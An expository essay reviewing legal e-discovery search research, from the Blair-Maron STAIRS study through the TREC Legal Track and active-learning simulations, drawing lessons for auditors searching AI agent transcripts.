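With 150 relevant documents in the collection, a search with the average recall and precision would give the lawyer 38 documents, 30 of them relevant. The other 120 would be among nearly 40,000 documents the lawyer never sees, so elusion would be only 0.3%. On nine of the 40 requests, every document the lawyer received was relevant, but recall was only 2.8% to 18.9%.

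Blair connects this with what the information scientist Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance" in 1960. In a large collection, almost any reasonable query finds something useful, and people take this as a sign that they have found most of what is there.

The evidence gives little support to the idea that the lawyers simply mistook precision for recall. They sometimes asked for more searching after a batch in which every document was relevant, and they accepted other searches after precision had dropped sharply. When they accepted the first batch, its precision averaged about 85%, which was not significantly above the overall average.

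The lawyers' memory also helped less than one might expect. They and the paralegals had seen every document during the year they spent selecting the collection. Blair thinks they remembered roughly what the documents said, but not the exact words or how many there were. Occasionally a lawyer recalled more documents than the search had found and asked for another attempt, but still came to believe that the search had passed 75%.

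### Objections and answers

The best-known criticism came from Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on automatic text search. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), he pointed out that Blair and Maron had recommended human indexing, in which people assign subject terms to each document, without testing it. Blair acknowledged this in 1996.

Salton also argued that 20% recall at such high precision was normal, and even good. He compared STAIRS with MEDLARS, a medical literature service with over 700,000 documents and professional indexers. MEDLARS's narrow searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, almost the same as STAIRS. Its average searches had 58% recall and 50% precision, and its broadest searches returned 500 to 600 documents, with 89% recall and 20% precision. On this view, the lawyers could have found much more by broadening their queries and reading more irrelevant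 documents. In a NASA test with 44,000 titles and abstracts, a collection slightly larger than the lawyers', word searches had 78% recall, compared with 56% for human indexing. Salton concluded that the size of a collection mattered little.

Blair doubts that recall figures from different studies can be compared like this, because they depend on how hard the evaluators looked for missed documents. Evaluators who give up early find few misses and report high recall. In 1986 he had already cited Swanson's criticism that the MEDLARS study's recall estimates were biased. This is a reason to distrust Salton's comparison, though it doesn't establish the correct MEDLARS figures.

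Salton's argument doesn't explain the lawyers' overconfidence. They were aiming for 75% recall and could broaden their queries as often as they liked, and they stopped because they thought they had reached that target. If 20% recall is typical of precise searches, other people who stop when their results are precise may be missing just as much.

Blair and Maron argue that the searchers were not to blame, even though the researchers eventually found words that retrieved missed documents. They compare expecting searchers to find those words to selling someone a combination lock and leaving them to work out the combination. The researchers had over 40 years of experience between them and sometimes spent more than 40 hours on one request, yet they thought they might have found fewer than half of the missed documents. The searchers were also competent enough that IBM brought potential customers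 to watch them use STAIRS. When the lawyers repeated five of the paralegals' searches, average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, but five searches are too few to show a real difference.

The age of the software matters less than it may seem. STAIRS could rank results with five simple formulas, but none of the rankings correlated significantly with the lawyers' ratings. Better formulas exist now, but STAIRS ranked only the documents that a Boolean query had already selected. As in any two-stage search, no formula could have recovered documents that the first stage missed. STAIRS also had a thesaurus, which took an engineer 18 months to build and cost about $150,000. Using it turned up no relevant documents that ordinary queries had missed, because it linked engineering terms and the lawyers needed the different terms people used for the legal issues.

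### How far one case goes

Blair calls 20% a "best" case, since the searchers knew the documents so well and the true figure was probably lower. But one lawsuit is limited evidence, and files in which people write evasively about their own mistakes may be harder to search than most. Blair mentions a study of case law by Daniel Dabney and internal tests at the legal publisher Westlaw that also found poor recall, though he knew of the Westlaw tests only through personal communication.

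He had also become less hostile to full-text search by 1996. In the late 1970s it cost $26 to type and check each document, or about $1 million for the whole collection, and he and Maron didn't think the results were worth the money. Once most documents were created digitally, he considered full-text search "arguably better than nothing", but still inadequate on its own when a search had to find nearly every relevant document. He expected it to work better in newspaper archives, where an article about IBM will almost certainly contain the name.

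The 20% figure doesn't predict the recall of a particular pattern on agent transcripts, because they mix predictable commands with much freer description. But this one case shows that experienced people with a strong interest in the result can overestimate their recall almost fourfold. An auditor who is confident in a search, or who sees that most of the flagged transcripts contain real episodes, still doesn't know how many episodes the search missed.

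The study also can't show whether a learned search would have done better, because nobody ran one on the BART files. The evaluation took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. Jason Baron, a lawyer at the US National Archives, read Blair and Maron's article after his agency searched White House emails for the tobacco case. He found little current research on which methods worked best for lawyers. Baron (2007) describes in *The TREC Legal Track* how he and others then organised a test of different search methods on the same documents and requests.

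## Shared test collections: Boolean queries against ranked search

The test that Baron helped organise became the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of yearly workshops at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. TREC's organisers give every team the same documents and search requests, and score all the results the same way. The Legal Track ran from 2006 to 2011. Its main task until 2008 was the ad hoc task, in which a system received a request, searched once and returned a ranked list.

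The organisers compared these lists with the results of Boolean queries that lawyers had negotiated. In 2007 and 2008, the Boolean queries found only about a fifth to a quarter of the relevant documents. Yet in 2007, none of the 68 competing runs found more relevant documents than the Boolean queries did when limited to a list of the same length.

### The archive and the negotiated queries

The documents came from US states' lawsuits against five tobacco companies and two research institutes. The settlement required these organisations to publish everything they had handed over in discovery. The test collection has 6,910,192 records, including letters, budgets, scientific articles and some email. Most are scanned pages with text produced by optical character recognition (OCR).

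Lawyers from the Sedona Conference wrote fictional complaints and document requests to go with them. One 2007 complaint concerned radioactive phosphate in candy and drinking water. Another accused a tobacco company of securities fraud over its "Smoke Longer, Feel Younger" campaign, which relied on 1960s folk music.

For each request, two lawyers played the opposing sides and negotiated a Boolean query. The defendant usually proposed a narrow query, the plaintiff answered with a broad one, and they settled somewhere in between. *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference*, edited by Voorhees and Buckland (2008), lists all three versions for each request in 2007. These are the queries for documents about "an exclusivity clause in a sugar contract", with an exclamation mark as the truncation operator:

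```
Defendant: "sugar contract" AND "exclusivity clause"
Plaintiff: sugar AND (contract! OR agreement! OR deal! OR exclusiv!)
Final:     (sugar w/20 (contract! OR agreement! OR deal!)) AND exclusiv!
```

Real lawyers seldom negotiated like this at the time, according to Baron, so the final queries were probably better than the keyword lists used in many lawsuits. Unlike the lawyers in the BART case, though, the two lawyers did not read a batch of results and revise the query.

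The negotiations reduced recall a lot. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, by Oard, Hedin and colleagues, reports average figures for each stage. Assessors that year also marked some documents as highly relevant.

| Query | Documents matched | Precision | Recall | Recall of highly relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's proposal | 3,180 | 41% | 4% | 6% |
| Plaintiff's reply | 219,606 | 23% | 43% | 57% |
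| First agreed query | 93,190 | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Final query | 40,402 | 28% | 24% | 33% |

Between the plaintiff's reply and the final query, the number of matches fell by more than 80%, but precision rose by only five percentage points. The last cut was made partly because the organisers wanted no more than 100,000 matches per request. Tomlinson (2008), in *Experiments with the Negotiated Boolean Queries of the TREC 2007 Legal Discovery Track*, found a similar loss of relevant documents the year before and suspected that the plaintiffs did not realise how many they were conceding.

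### Recall at B

A ranked list has no natural end, and a system can always raise its recall by returning more documents. To make the comparison fair, the organisers cut each ranked list at B, the number of documents that the final Boolean query matched. If R is the number of relevant documents in the collection, then

recall at B = (relevant documents among the first B) / R.

The Boolean query's recall is its recall at B. Since both lists contain B documents, recall at B equals precision at B multiplied by B/R, so the list with higher recall also has higher precision. The published estimates can deviate slightly from this relationship because they come from samples.

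Recall at B, the number of documents the Boolean query matches, can't exceed B/R, where R is the number of relevant documents. This limit is low when the query is narrow and the request is broad. One query about folk music and cigarette sales matched 331 documents, while an estimated 38,650 were relevant, so no list of 331 documents could have recall above 0.9%. The Boolean query's recall was 0.6%. In 2007, R exceeded B on 27 of the 43 requests. The published figures imply that a perfect search limited to B documents would have had an average recall of about 54%.

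The Boolean queries' average recall of 22% that year therefore partly reflects the organisers' decision to use only queries that matched between 100 and 25,000 documents. The organisers acknowledged that these queries might be narrower than those in real lawsuits. Some participants also objected to the measure, because lawyers have to produce the relevant documents without a list length fixed in advance.

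### One request in numbers

The final query about sugar contracts matched 294 documents. Between them, all the teams' runs returned 341,624 different documents for this request. An assessor looked at a sample of 506 and judged 11 relevant. Ten of these counted as one document each. The eleventh had an 11.6% chance of entering the sample, so it counted as 1/0.116, or 8.6 documents. That gives an estimated total of 18.6 relevant documents.

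Tomlinson, who worked at the software company Open Text, submitted the Boolean query and also a ranked search that used the same words without requiring any of them. Their first 294 documents compare as follows:

| Search | Relevant documents in the sample | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated Boolean query | 5 | 27% |
| Ranked search with the same words | 7 | 79% |
| Both searches together | at least 10 | at least 95% |

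The ranked search returned three relevant documents that did not contain the word "sugar" and two that referred to "quota law" instead of exclusivity. The Boolean query could not match any of them. But the ranked search missed at least three of the five documents that the Boolean query found.

The gap between the two searches depends heavily on the document that counted as 8.6, which only the ranked search found. Without that document, recall is 50% for the Boolean query, 60% for the ranked search and at least 90% for both together. Combining the searches still helps a lot, though a reviewer would have to read up to 588 documents instead of 294.

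Most ranked runs did worse than Tomlinson's on this request. The median run's recall at B was 16%, below the Boolean query's, while the best run reached 89%. A ranked search can do much better than a Boolean query, but a team that switches to one may well find fewer relevant documents.

### Results from 2006 to 2008

| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests scored | 39 | 43 | 26 |
| Teams and submitted runs | 6 teams, 31 runs | 12 teams, 68 runs | 10 teams, 64 runs |
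| Longest list allowed per request | 5,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Matches for the final Boolean query | 1 to 128,195 | 5,004 on average | 40,402 on average |
| Found by the Boolean query | 57% of known relevant documents | 22% of the estimated total | 24% of the estimated total |
| Best submitted run at B | not measured | 22%, the Boolean query itself | 33% |
| Best submitted run at full length | not measured | 47% | 56% |

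The 57% in 2006 is not comparable with the later figures because it is a share of the "known relevant" documents, meaning those that volunteers had judged relevant. The volunteers judged about 800 documents per request, mostly from near the top of the submitted lists. Tomlinson later estimated that they had judged fewer than 20% of all the relevant documents, so the Boolean queries' true recall was probably far below 57%.

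The 2006 figures are more useful for showing that different searches found different documents. A research assistant who knew the archive well and looked for documents that automatic systems were likely to miss found another 11% of the known relevant documents. The remaining 32% were found only by the other systems. Baron called these documents "dark matter", but cautioned that the figure combines all the other methods and does not show that any one of them would have found a particular document. Individually, the best runs from three of the teams performed almost identically, and one of the three was the Boolean baseline.

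In 2007 the organisers sampled much deeper into the lists. The Boolean queries averaged 29% precision. Their recall ranged from 0% to 100% and was below 10% on 23 of the 43 requests. The teams had received the Boolean queries' matches in advance and could have built on them, yet no run had a higher average recall at B than the Boolean queries. The Boolean query beat the median run on 31 requests, tied on four and lost on eight.

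The comparison changes if a reviewer can read more documents. Over its full list, usually 25,000 documents, the median run had higher recall than the Boolean query on 33 requests. About 10% of the median run's documents between ranks 20,001 and 25,000 were still relevant, so the systems could have found more with longer lists.

The Boolean queries lost their lead in 2008. A run from the University of Waterloo that merged several search methods had 33% recall at B, compared with 24% for the Boolean queries. One of Open Text's runs, which used only the words of the request, reached 28%. Some of the successful runs used the same techniques as in 2007, so better software can't be the whole explanation. Oard and colleagues could not tell whether the change came from the requests, small improvements to the systems or the way the lawyers wrote the queries. The requests were broader than in 2007,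 with an average of 82,403 relevant documents each, up from 16,904.

### Why combining methods helped more than switching

Boolean queries did best when one word was essential. For a request about health problems caused by phosphate fertilisers, the final query required a word beginning with "phosphat" and had a recall of 94%. When Tomlinson removed the operators, that word became one of 21 search terms. Many of the top-ranked documents did not mention phosphate, and recall at B fell to 8%.

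The same happened with a request about the chemistry of why onions make people cry. The Boolean query had 78% recall and the ranked search 3%. One relevant document was 105 pages long and referred to the chemical properties of onions only in passing, which was enough for the Boolean query to match it. Many of the top-ranked documents repeated the other search words but did not mention onions.

As in the BART case, required words excluded relevant documents that were worded differently. One request was for scientific studies on indoor air quality and health. The final query, `(scien! OR stud! OR research) AND ("air quality" w/15 health)`, missed a document that mentioned the "largest study ever" of whether secondary smoke causes cancer, because the text lacked required words such as "air" or "health". A run from Dartmouth College returned it, but only at rank 19,609.

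Allowing more distance between the words would not have solved this. When Tomlinson doubled every distance in the Boolean queries, average recall rose only from 22% to 24%. A ranked search without the operators reached 36% recall when it returned up to 25,000 documents, but its average recall in the first B documents was 16%, compared with 22% for the Boolean query. The Boolean query did better on 26 requests, the ranked search did better on 16, and they tied on one. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 12 points in the Boolean query's favour to 2 points in the ranked search's favour, so these 43 requests don't establish which has better recall, though precision at B was significantly lower for the ranked search.

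An auditor who replaces one method with the other gains some documents and loses others. An auditor who reads the results of both gets

combined recall = r₁ + r₂ − r₁₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the two methods' recalls and r₁₂ is the share of relevant documents that both found. The smaller the overlap, the more the second method adds.

Waterloo's runs from 2007 show what happened when one team combined its methods:

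| Waterloo run | Recall at B | Recall at full length |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the Boolean query | 17% | 20% |
| Based on the wording of the request | 12% | 39% |
| Merged, using both | 19% | 47% |

The merged run beat the other two at both lengths, but it fell short of the 22% recall at B that the organisers' run of the negotiated query achieved.

Merging methods into a list of fixed length is harder than reading both sets of results, because each document that one method adds pushes another out. Tomlinson's merged run had 19% recall at B, less than the Boolean query alone. He gave the Boolean results three times the weight of one of the ranked searches, but did not put the scores on the same scale. On the phosphate request, the Boolean scores ran from 232 down to 1, while the lowest scores in the two ranked lists were 189 and 213. Documents near the bottom of the Boolean list therefore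 had little chance of making the merged list. The poor result is stronger evidence against this way of adding scores than against merging in general. Waterloo's merged run in 2008 beat the Boolean query at the same length.

For transcripts, these results support adding a ranked search to a pattern search and reading everything that either one finds. They give much less support for dropping the pattern search.

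### Giving the systems labelled examples

In the ad hoc task, the systems had no labelled documents for the new requests. The relevance feedback task of 2007 and 2008 supplied some by reusing old requests and the assessors' earlier judgements. It scored the systems only on documents that nobody had judged before. The labels came from a fixed set, so a system could not get a person's labels for new documents as it ran, as it can in continuous active learning.

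In 2007 Carnegie Mellon University trained support vector machines on the labels. Its recall at B was 38.0%, up from 35.3% without labels but still just below the Boolean query's 38.6%. However, the median of the five runs that used labels beat the Boolean query on seven of the ten requests.

The 2008 task used F1, which combines precision P and recall R in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Each system now had to choose where to end its list. The Boolean query averaged 0.14 over 12 requests, the highest of any run. The median was 0.09 for runs without labels and 0.06 for runs with them. A poor choice of list length could lower a run's score even when it ranked many relevant documents near the top. One run that used labels scored 0.13 with the list lengths its team had chosen, but would have scored 0.31 if it had ended each list at the estimated number of relevant documents.

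Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues report in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* that a batch task with the same basic design replaced the ad hoc and feedback tasks in 2009. It was the track's last work on the scanned tobacco documents. The organisers were moving to 569,034 email messages and 278,757 attachments from the energy company Enron. These were closer to what lawyers now had to search.

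### How far to trust the comparison

Scanning errors made the documents harder to search. In the document on air quality, the phrase about gas released from compounds in shower water appeared as "Ras released f rom volatile organtc compounds in .houer water". A query for "shower" can't match ".houer", and a ranking based on whole words can't use it either. Some teams searched for short sequences of characters to get around such errors. About 115,000 records had no recognised text. Agent transcripts don't have these problems, so word searches may work somewhat better on them.

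The recall estimates for individual requests are very uncertain. Assessors judged between about 500 and 1,000 documents per request, out of several hundred thousand the systems returned. Seven requests went through the process in both 2007 and 2008, the second time with deeper lists and new assessors. For one of them, about removing phosphate from water, the estimated number of relevant documents rose from 83 to 36,821. Oard and colleagues could not say how much of such changes came from the sampling, the assessors or the different runs. The averages over all requests are more reliable, but a difference of two or three points between methods means little.

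The assessors often disagreed about relevance. In 2008, new assessors reviewed 116 documents that earlier assessors had judged relevant, and agreed that 66 were. For a request about accounting rules, they judged all ten documents not relevant. Disagreement on this scale makes the exact recall figures doubtful, though earlier studies generally found that disagreement had little effect on which systems scored higher.

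The estimates leave out relevant documents that no system returned. In 2007 assessors judged 446 random documents from outside the submitted lists and marked three as relevant. At that rate there would be almost 50,000 more relevant documents per request, and the Boolean queries' recall would be far below 22%. The organisers then read the three documents and thought that none was relevant. The recall estimate is still uncertain, because even a true rate of one in 1,000 would add more than 5,000 relevant documents per request.

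The track's results are also weak evidence about today's learned search. Most of the ranked systems weighted the words of a request or query with formulas such as BM25, and often added related words. A few used statistical methods that group words by how they occur together. None used a modern embedding model or a language model that could read a document and decide whether it described an exclusivity clause. The results are therefore more a comparison of Boolean queries with word weighting than of keyword search with a model's judgement.

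Finally, nobody could correct a search in the ad hoc task after seeing its results. This limited both Boolean and ranked search. A lawyer who noticed "quota law" in one document could have added it to the query, and a ranking system could have learned from the lawyer's labels. The research assistant in 2006 did search repeatedly, and she outscored every automatic run on a standard measure of precision, though her knowledge of the archive may explain much of her advantage. In 2008 the organisers redesigned a separate interactive task so that teams of people and software could refine their searches and consult a lawyer about what counted as relevant.

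## Human-and-machine teams: the TREC interactive task

The redesigned interactive task ran from 2008 to 2010 and gave teams weeks to search. The best teams found about three quarters of the relevant documents with few false alarms. One used queries written by experts, and another used keyword search followed by a trained classifier. Most teams did much worse, and the scores depended heavily on who judged relevance.

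### How the task worked

Each request had a topic authority, a lawyer who played the senior attorney responsible for the client's response. Oard and colleagues explain that a review team in a real case has to apply one lawyer's view of relevance to the whole collection. That view is rarely obvious from the request. One request in 2008 asked for documents about payments to foreign officials but left open whether legitimate payments counted. Each team could use up to ten hours of the topic authority's time, for example by phoning or sending sample documents. The team then had to sort the whole collection into relevant and not relevant.

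To score the results, the organisers grouped the documents by which teams had submitted them. With three teams, there were 2³ = 8 groups, including one for documents that no team submitted. The organisers drew a random sample from each group, and law students or professional reviewers judged the samples using the topic authority's guidelines. Teams could then appeal any judgement they thought was wrong, and the topic authority made the final decision.

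### The spread among teams

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Scanned tobacco documents | Enron email | Enron email |
| Requests | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Teams and submitted results | 4 teams, 7 results | 11 teams, 24 results | 12 teams, 22 results |
| Recall | 0.3% to 62.4% | 2.9% to 86.5% | 1.9% to 80.1% |
| Precision | 23.4% to 86.6% | 7.7% to 91.5% | 1.7% to 86.7% |

The 2009 scores leave out one request because the teams made too few appeals for the organisers to trust the judgements.

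In 2008 the best result came from H5, a San Francisco company that searches documents for lawyers. On a request about retail marketing of cigarettes, it had 62.4% recall and 81.0% precision. The other three teams had similar precision (71% to 80%) but much lower recall (3% to 16%). H5 spent 485 minutes with the topic authority, while the others spent 5 to 105 minutes. In 2009 teams that spent more time with the topic authority also tended to score higher, but Hedin and colleagues could not rule out chance.

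In 2009, the ZL Technologies team tested the common shortcut of searching only selected employees' mailboxes. Its recall was 17.5% when it searched every mailbox and 2.9% when it searched only the selected ones. An auditor who searches only the runs of a few suspect models or tasks takes the same kind of risk.

A team's success did not always carry over to the next year. The University of Waterloo achieved recall between 67% and 87% on its four requests in 2009. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) reports that another Waterloo group, with some advice from a member of the 2009 team, achieved recall of 2%, 17% and 13% on three new requests in 2010.

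### How much appeals changed the scores

Topic authorities upheld 79% of the appeals in 2008 and about 91% in 2009. The sampling counts that Hedin and colleagues published make it possible to calculate what H5 and Waterloo would have scored in 2009 without any appeals:

| Request | Team | Estimated relevant messages, before and after appeals | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | Waterloo | 22,800 → 1,500 | 4% | 78% |
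| Deals under the accounting rule FAS 140 | Waterloo | 11,400 → 3,800 | 16% | 67% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 3,400 → 1,700 | 16% | 86% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | H5 | 4,600 → 3,200 | 14% | 76% |
| Football and gambling | Waterloo | 7,500 → 8,500 | 71% | 76% |

The large changes came mostly from messages that no team had submitted. For the request about prepay deals, the organisers sampled 1,927 of these 562,971 messages, so each sampled message represented about 292. The reviewers marked 72 of the sampled messages as relevant, which implied that there were about 21,000 relevant messages that no team had submitted. After the appeals, only one of the 72 still counted as relevant, but without it Waterloo's recall would be 96% instead of 78%.

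Teams that appealed more of their disagreements with the reviewers gained more. H5 appealed 98% of them and Waterloo between 56% and 95%, depending on the request. Only one of the other 19 results involved appeals against more than 60%. Hedin and colleagues point out that a team that understood the topic authority's views well would both search well and appeal well, so appeals may not explain the whole pattern.

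In 2008 and 2009, teams that appealed a judgement explained in writing why they thought it was wrong. In 2010 the organisers stopped this and didn't tell the topic authorities which messages a team had appealed or how the reviewers had judged them. The topic authorities changed 38% of the appealed judgements that year, a much smaller share than in 2009. The teams' arguments may have swayed them in earlier years. But the requests and most of the lawyers were also different in 2010, and the 2010 figure is based on whole messages, while the earlier ones are based on individual documents.

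The topic authorities also changed 24% of the unappealed judgements they reviewed in 2010. That figure probably overstates the error rate among all unappealed judgements, since the organisers gave priority to doubtful cases. Hedin and colleagues, citing work by William Webber and others, warn that errors in unappealed judgements could put the true scores outside the published confidence intervals.

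### The comparison with people reading everything

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared Waterloo's and H5's 2009 results with manual review, in which people read every document. In technology-assisted review, people read only some of the documents and software helps to classify the rest. Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, worked on Waterloo's 2009 entry, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer, was the topic authority for H5's requests in 2008 and 2009.

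Nobody had read the whole Enron collection, so Grossman and Cormack used the reviewers' original judgements on the samples to estimate how those reviewers would have scored on all of it. For both sides, they treated the judgements after appeals as correct.

| Request | Technology-assisted: recall | Precision | Manual: recall | Precision | Manual reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay deals (Waterloo) | 77.8% | 91.2% | 75.6% | 5.0% | Mostly law students |
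| FAS 140 deals (Waterloo) | 67.3% | 88.4% | 79.9% | 26.7% | Mostly law students |
| Financial forecasts (Waterloo) | 86.5% | 69.2% | 25.2% | 12.5% | Professionals |
| Destroying or keeping documents (H5) | 76.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 25.5% | Professionals |
| Football and gambling (Waterloo) | 76.1% | 90.7% | 79.0% | 89.0% | Professionals |
| Average | 76.7% | 84.7% | 59.3% | 31.7% | |

The teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection for each request. Their average precision was far higher than the reviewers', a statistically significant difference. The difference in average recall is not statistically significant and comes almost entirely from two requests. On two others, the reviewers had slightly higher recall than Waterloo.

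Grossman and Cormack also read 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had missed on the last two requests. They classed 65% as plain errors, 31% as misreadings of the guidelines and only 4% as debatable. The plain errors included an email demanding $80 in fantasy football dues and another whose sender would be "shredding 'till 11am". These percentages probably make the reviewers look worse than they were, because Grossman and Cormack did the classifying themselves and looked only at documents on which the team and the topic authority had both disagreed with the reviewer.

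### Expert queries and a trained classifier

Grossman and Cormack compared the teams only with people reading everything, so these results don't show that machine learning beats keyword search. Their definition of technology-assisted review includes keyword and Boolean search, and H5's method was a form of that kind of search.

H5 first worked out in detail what the topic authority considered relevant. It then wrote many narrow queries, partly with automated help. Each query might match only a few documents, but nearly all of those would be relevant, and together the queries were meant to cover most of the relevant documents. H5 drew samples to measure precision and recall, revised the queries and repeated the process. It read 20,000 documents over seven or eight weeks and declined to say how many hours its staff had worked.

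Waterloo began with keyword search too. Its searchers read and labelled about 12,500 documents across four requests, at 22 seconds per document, and used the labels to train software originally built to filter spam. The software ranked the remaining documents, and people labelled about 50,000 of them from the top down, at three seconds each. They went back to keyword search whenever they learned something new. A person had read every document Waterloo submitted. The work took 118 hours, or about 30 per request.

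H5's 76% recall shows that keyword search can do far better than the 20% in the BART lawsuit. Unlike the BART lawyers, H5 estimated its recall from samples while it revised its queries.

The 2008 request about cigarette marketing allows a more direct comparison. In 2009 the organisers used it again and had new assessors judge a new sample. Hedin and colleagues report these scores:

| Search | Documents returned | Recall | Precision |
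|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated Boolean query | 80,225 | 5% | 71% |
| Plaintiff's proposed Boolean query | 280,383 | 20% | 75% |
| H5's expert queries (2008) | 608,807 | 40% | 69% |
| Waterloo's system, trained on existing labels | 608,807 | 43% | 71% |

The expert queries and the trained system performed almost equally well. The negotiated query scored low partly because it returned too few documents to exceed 8% recall. Waterloo's system had an advantage over H5 because it could learn from the 6,500 judgements that assessors had made on this request in 2008. These results cover only one request, which the organisers chose partly because it had so many labels.

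Trained systems did worse when they had fewer labels and nobody added more during the search. In 2010 a separate task gave teams a fixed set of labelled Enron documents for each of eight requests, seven of them from the year before. The best system found an average of 50% of the relevant documents in its top 20,000. On the request about destroying documents, which had only 59 relevant examples, no system found more than 30%. H5 had found 76% on that request the year before with about 3,000 documents, though the copy of the collection and the assessors were different.

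The evidence therefore favours methods in which people keep correcting the search, by rewriting queries or labelling documents, rather than learned search over keyword search in general. Grossman and Cormack left open which kind of technology-assisted review works best, then studied that question in simulations published in 2014.

An auditor of agent transcripts who used H5's approach would need weeks of expert work at the start. Waterloo's approach depends on labelling each document in seconds, which isn't possible with long transcripts.

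### Objections to the comparison

Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams, knowing that these had the best results on their requests. They defend the choice by saying that they wanted to show that technology-assisted review can beat manual review, and that their statistically significant results remain so after a correction for having eleven teams to choose from. The correction addresses the worry that the two teams did well by luck, but a client who hires an ordinary team may not get similar results. The other 12 results on the same five requests had an average recall of 38%, compared with 59% for the manual reviewers.

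The manual reviewers may also have been unusually poor. One volunteer on the request about prepay deals marked 64% of the documents as relevant, compared with an average of 9% for the others. The volunteer had apparently misunderstood the assignment, and the organisers discarded their work. But inexperience can't explain the worst recall, since professional reviewers had recall of 25% and 37% on two requests. Grossman and Cormack argue that the comparison favoured manual review. The reviewers had more detailed guidelines than the teams, and their samples contained a higher share of relevant documents than the collection did. Reading hundreds of thousands of mostly irrelevant emails would probably have made them less attentive.

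I find the dependence on appeals harder to dismiss.

The decisions that raised the teams' recall also lowered the reviewers' precision. On the request about prepay deals, the 71 overturned judgements represented about 20,700 messages. These had counted as documents Waterloo missed, but now counted as false alarms by the reviewers, and they are the main reason the reviewers' precision was 5%. The comparison is fair if the topic authority was right, but the teams chose which judgements to challenge and had no reason to challenge errors in their own favour. Grossman and Cormack reply that errors shared by a team and the reviewers inflate both sides' scores equally, and that the errors the teams overlooked helped the reviewers.

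The evidence also comes from only five requests on one collection. The Enron emails were well known, and software companies often used them in demonstrations, so the teams and topic authorities may already have known the Enron story. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge this and say its effect is unclear.

### How often assessors disagree

Researchers often measure agreement between two assessors by overlap, the number of documents both marked relevant divided by the number marked relevant by at least one. If one assessor marks documents W, X, Y and Z relevant and another marks V, W and X, both marked two of the five documents, so the overlap is 40%.

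| Assessors | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Information specialists judging 49 search topics (Voorhees) | 42% to 49% |
| Two professional teams judging 5,000 documents from the Verizon–MCI merger (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot) | 28% |
| Each of those teams and the lawyers who originally reviewed the documents | 16% |
| Repeated judgements by the same review firms, TREC 2010 | 50% |

Grossman and Cormack collected the figures in the first three rows, and the last row comes from Cormack and colleagues. The 2010 reviewers gave the same answer both times on 91% of the messages. This is much higher than the 50% overlap because most of the agreement was on obviously irrelevant messages. On the request with the fewest relevant messages, agreement was highest, at 96%, but overlap was lowest, at 31%.

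Disagreement limits the recall that a search can appear to have. Suppose a search finds exactly the documents that one assessor considers relevant, and a second assessor, who marks the same number, scores it. If their overlap is J, then

measured recall = 2J / (1 + J).

An overlap of 50% gives a measured recall of 67%, and an overlap of 28% gives 44%. Voorhees similarly concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit. H5 and Waterloo exceeded that limit on all five requests in 2009. This was possible because they could ask the topic authority about relevance and appeal to the same person afterwards.

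Changing the assessor can change the score as much as changing the search. One of the teams in the merger study had 77% recall when a senior lawyer settled its disagreements with the other team, but 49% when the researchers used the original review as the standard. H5's result on cigarette marketing had 62% recall in 2008, but the same documents had 40% under the new judgements in 2009, a round that had no appeals.

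When relevant documents are rare, assessors' false alarms do even more damage. Let p be the prevalence and e the share of irrelevant documents that assessors wrongly mark as relevant. Even if the assessors recognise every relevant document, a perfect search will have

measured recall = p / (p + e·(1 − p)).

With one relevant document in 300 and an error rate of 1%, a perfect search would appear to have 25% recall. With one episode in 10,000 transcripts and an error rate of 0.1%, it would appear to have 9% recall.

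This happened with one of the tobacco requests that the organisers reused in 2009. The estimated number of relevant documents rose from 95 to 26,404, and three sampled documents accounted for more than 90% of the new total. Hedin and colleagues read all three and thought none was relevant. Participants at that year's conference suggested having someone recheck such documents before the organisers released the scores. An auditor who samples rejected transcripts can do this with little extra reading, because only the few that the first reader marked as episodes need a second look.

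## Simulated reviews: active learning and language-model reviewers

The teams in the TREC interactive task differed in skill, working hours and access to the topic authority, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the search method. Simulations hold these factors constant. In simulations published since 2014, continuous active learning required far less reading than a classifier trained on random documents, and a keyword search was the most reliable way to start it. Skilled human searchers seldom found more than an automatic version of this method. Newer studies test language models that judge relevance from written instructions. In one direct comparison with active learning, neither approach was clearly better.

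### How a simulated review works

A simulation needs a collection that people have already labelled. The software hides the labels from the search method. When the method picks a document, the software reveals its label, as if a reviewer had just read it, and the method can learn from it. Researchers count how many documents the method picks before it reaches a given recall. They can test many methods this way without paying anyone to read the collection again.

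Suppose four documents in a collection are relevant. One method selects a relevant document for review, then an irrelevant one, then two more relevant ones, so it reaches 75% recall after four documents. If another method needs eight documents to reach the same recall, it requires twice as much reading.

*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) reports such simulations on eight review tasks. Four were Enron requests from TREC 2009, including those about prepay deals and football. The other four, labelled A to D, came from real legal matters. The collections ranged from about 294,000 to 1.1 million documents, and 0.25% to 3.92% of the documents were relevant, depending on the task.

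Each task had two sets of labels. One set simulated a fallible reviewer, and the methods learned from it. The researchers used the other, more careful set to measure recall. On task A, only 31% of the documents that the simulated reviewer marked relevant were relevant by the careful labels, so the methods learned from many false positives.

### Choosing what people read

The experiment compared three ways of choosing documents for people to label, all with the same type of classifier:

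- Continuous active learning began with 1,000 documents drawn from the results of a keyword search. In each later round, the reviewer labelled the 1,000 highest-scoring documents.
- Uncertainty sampling began with the same 1,000 documents, but then the reviewer labelled those the classifier was least sure about. When training ended, the reviewer read the remaining documents from the top of the ranking.
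- Random training used randomly chosen documents, and the reviewer then read from the top of the ranking.

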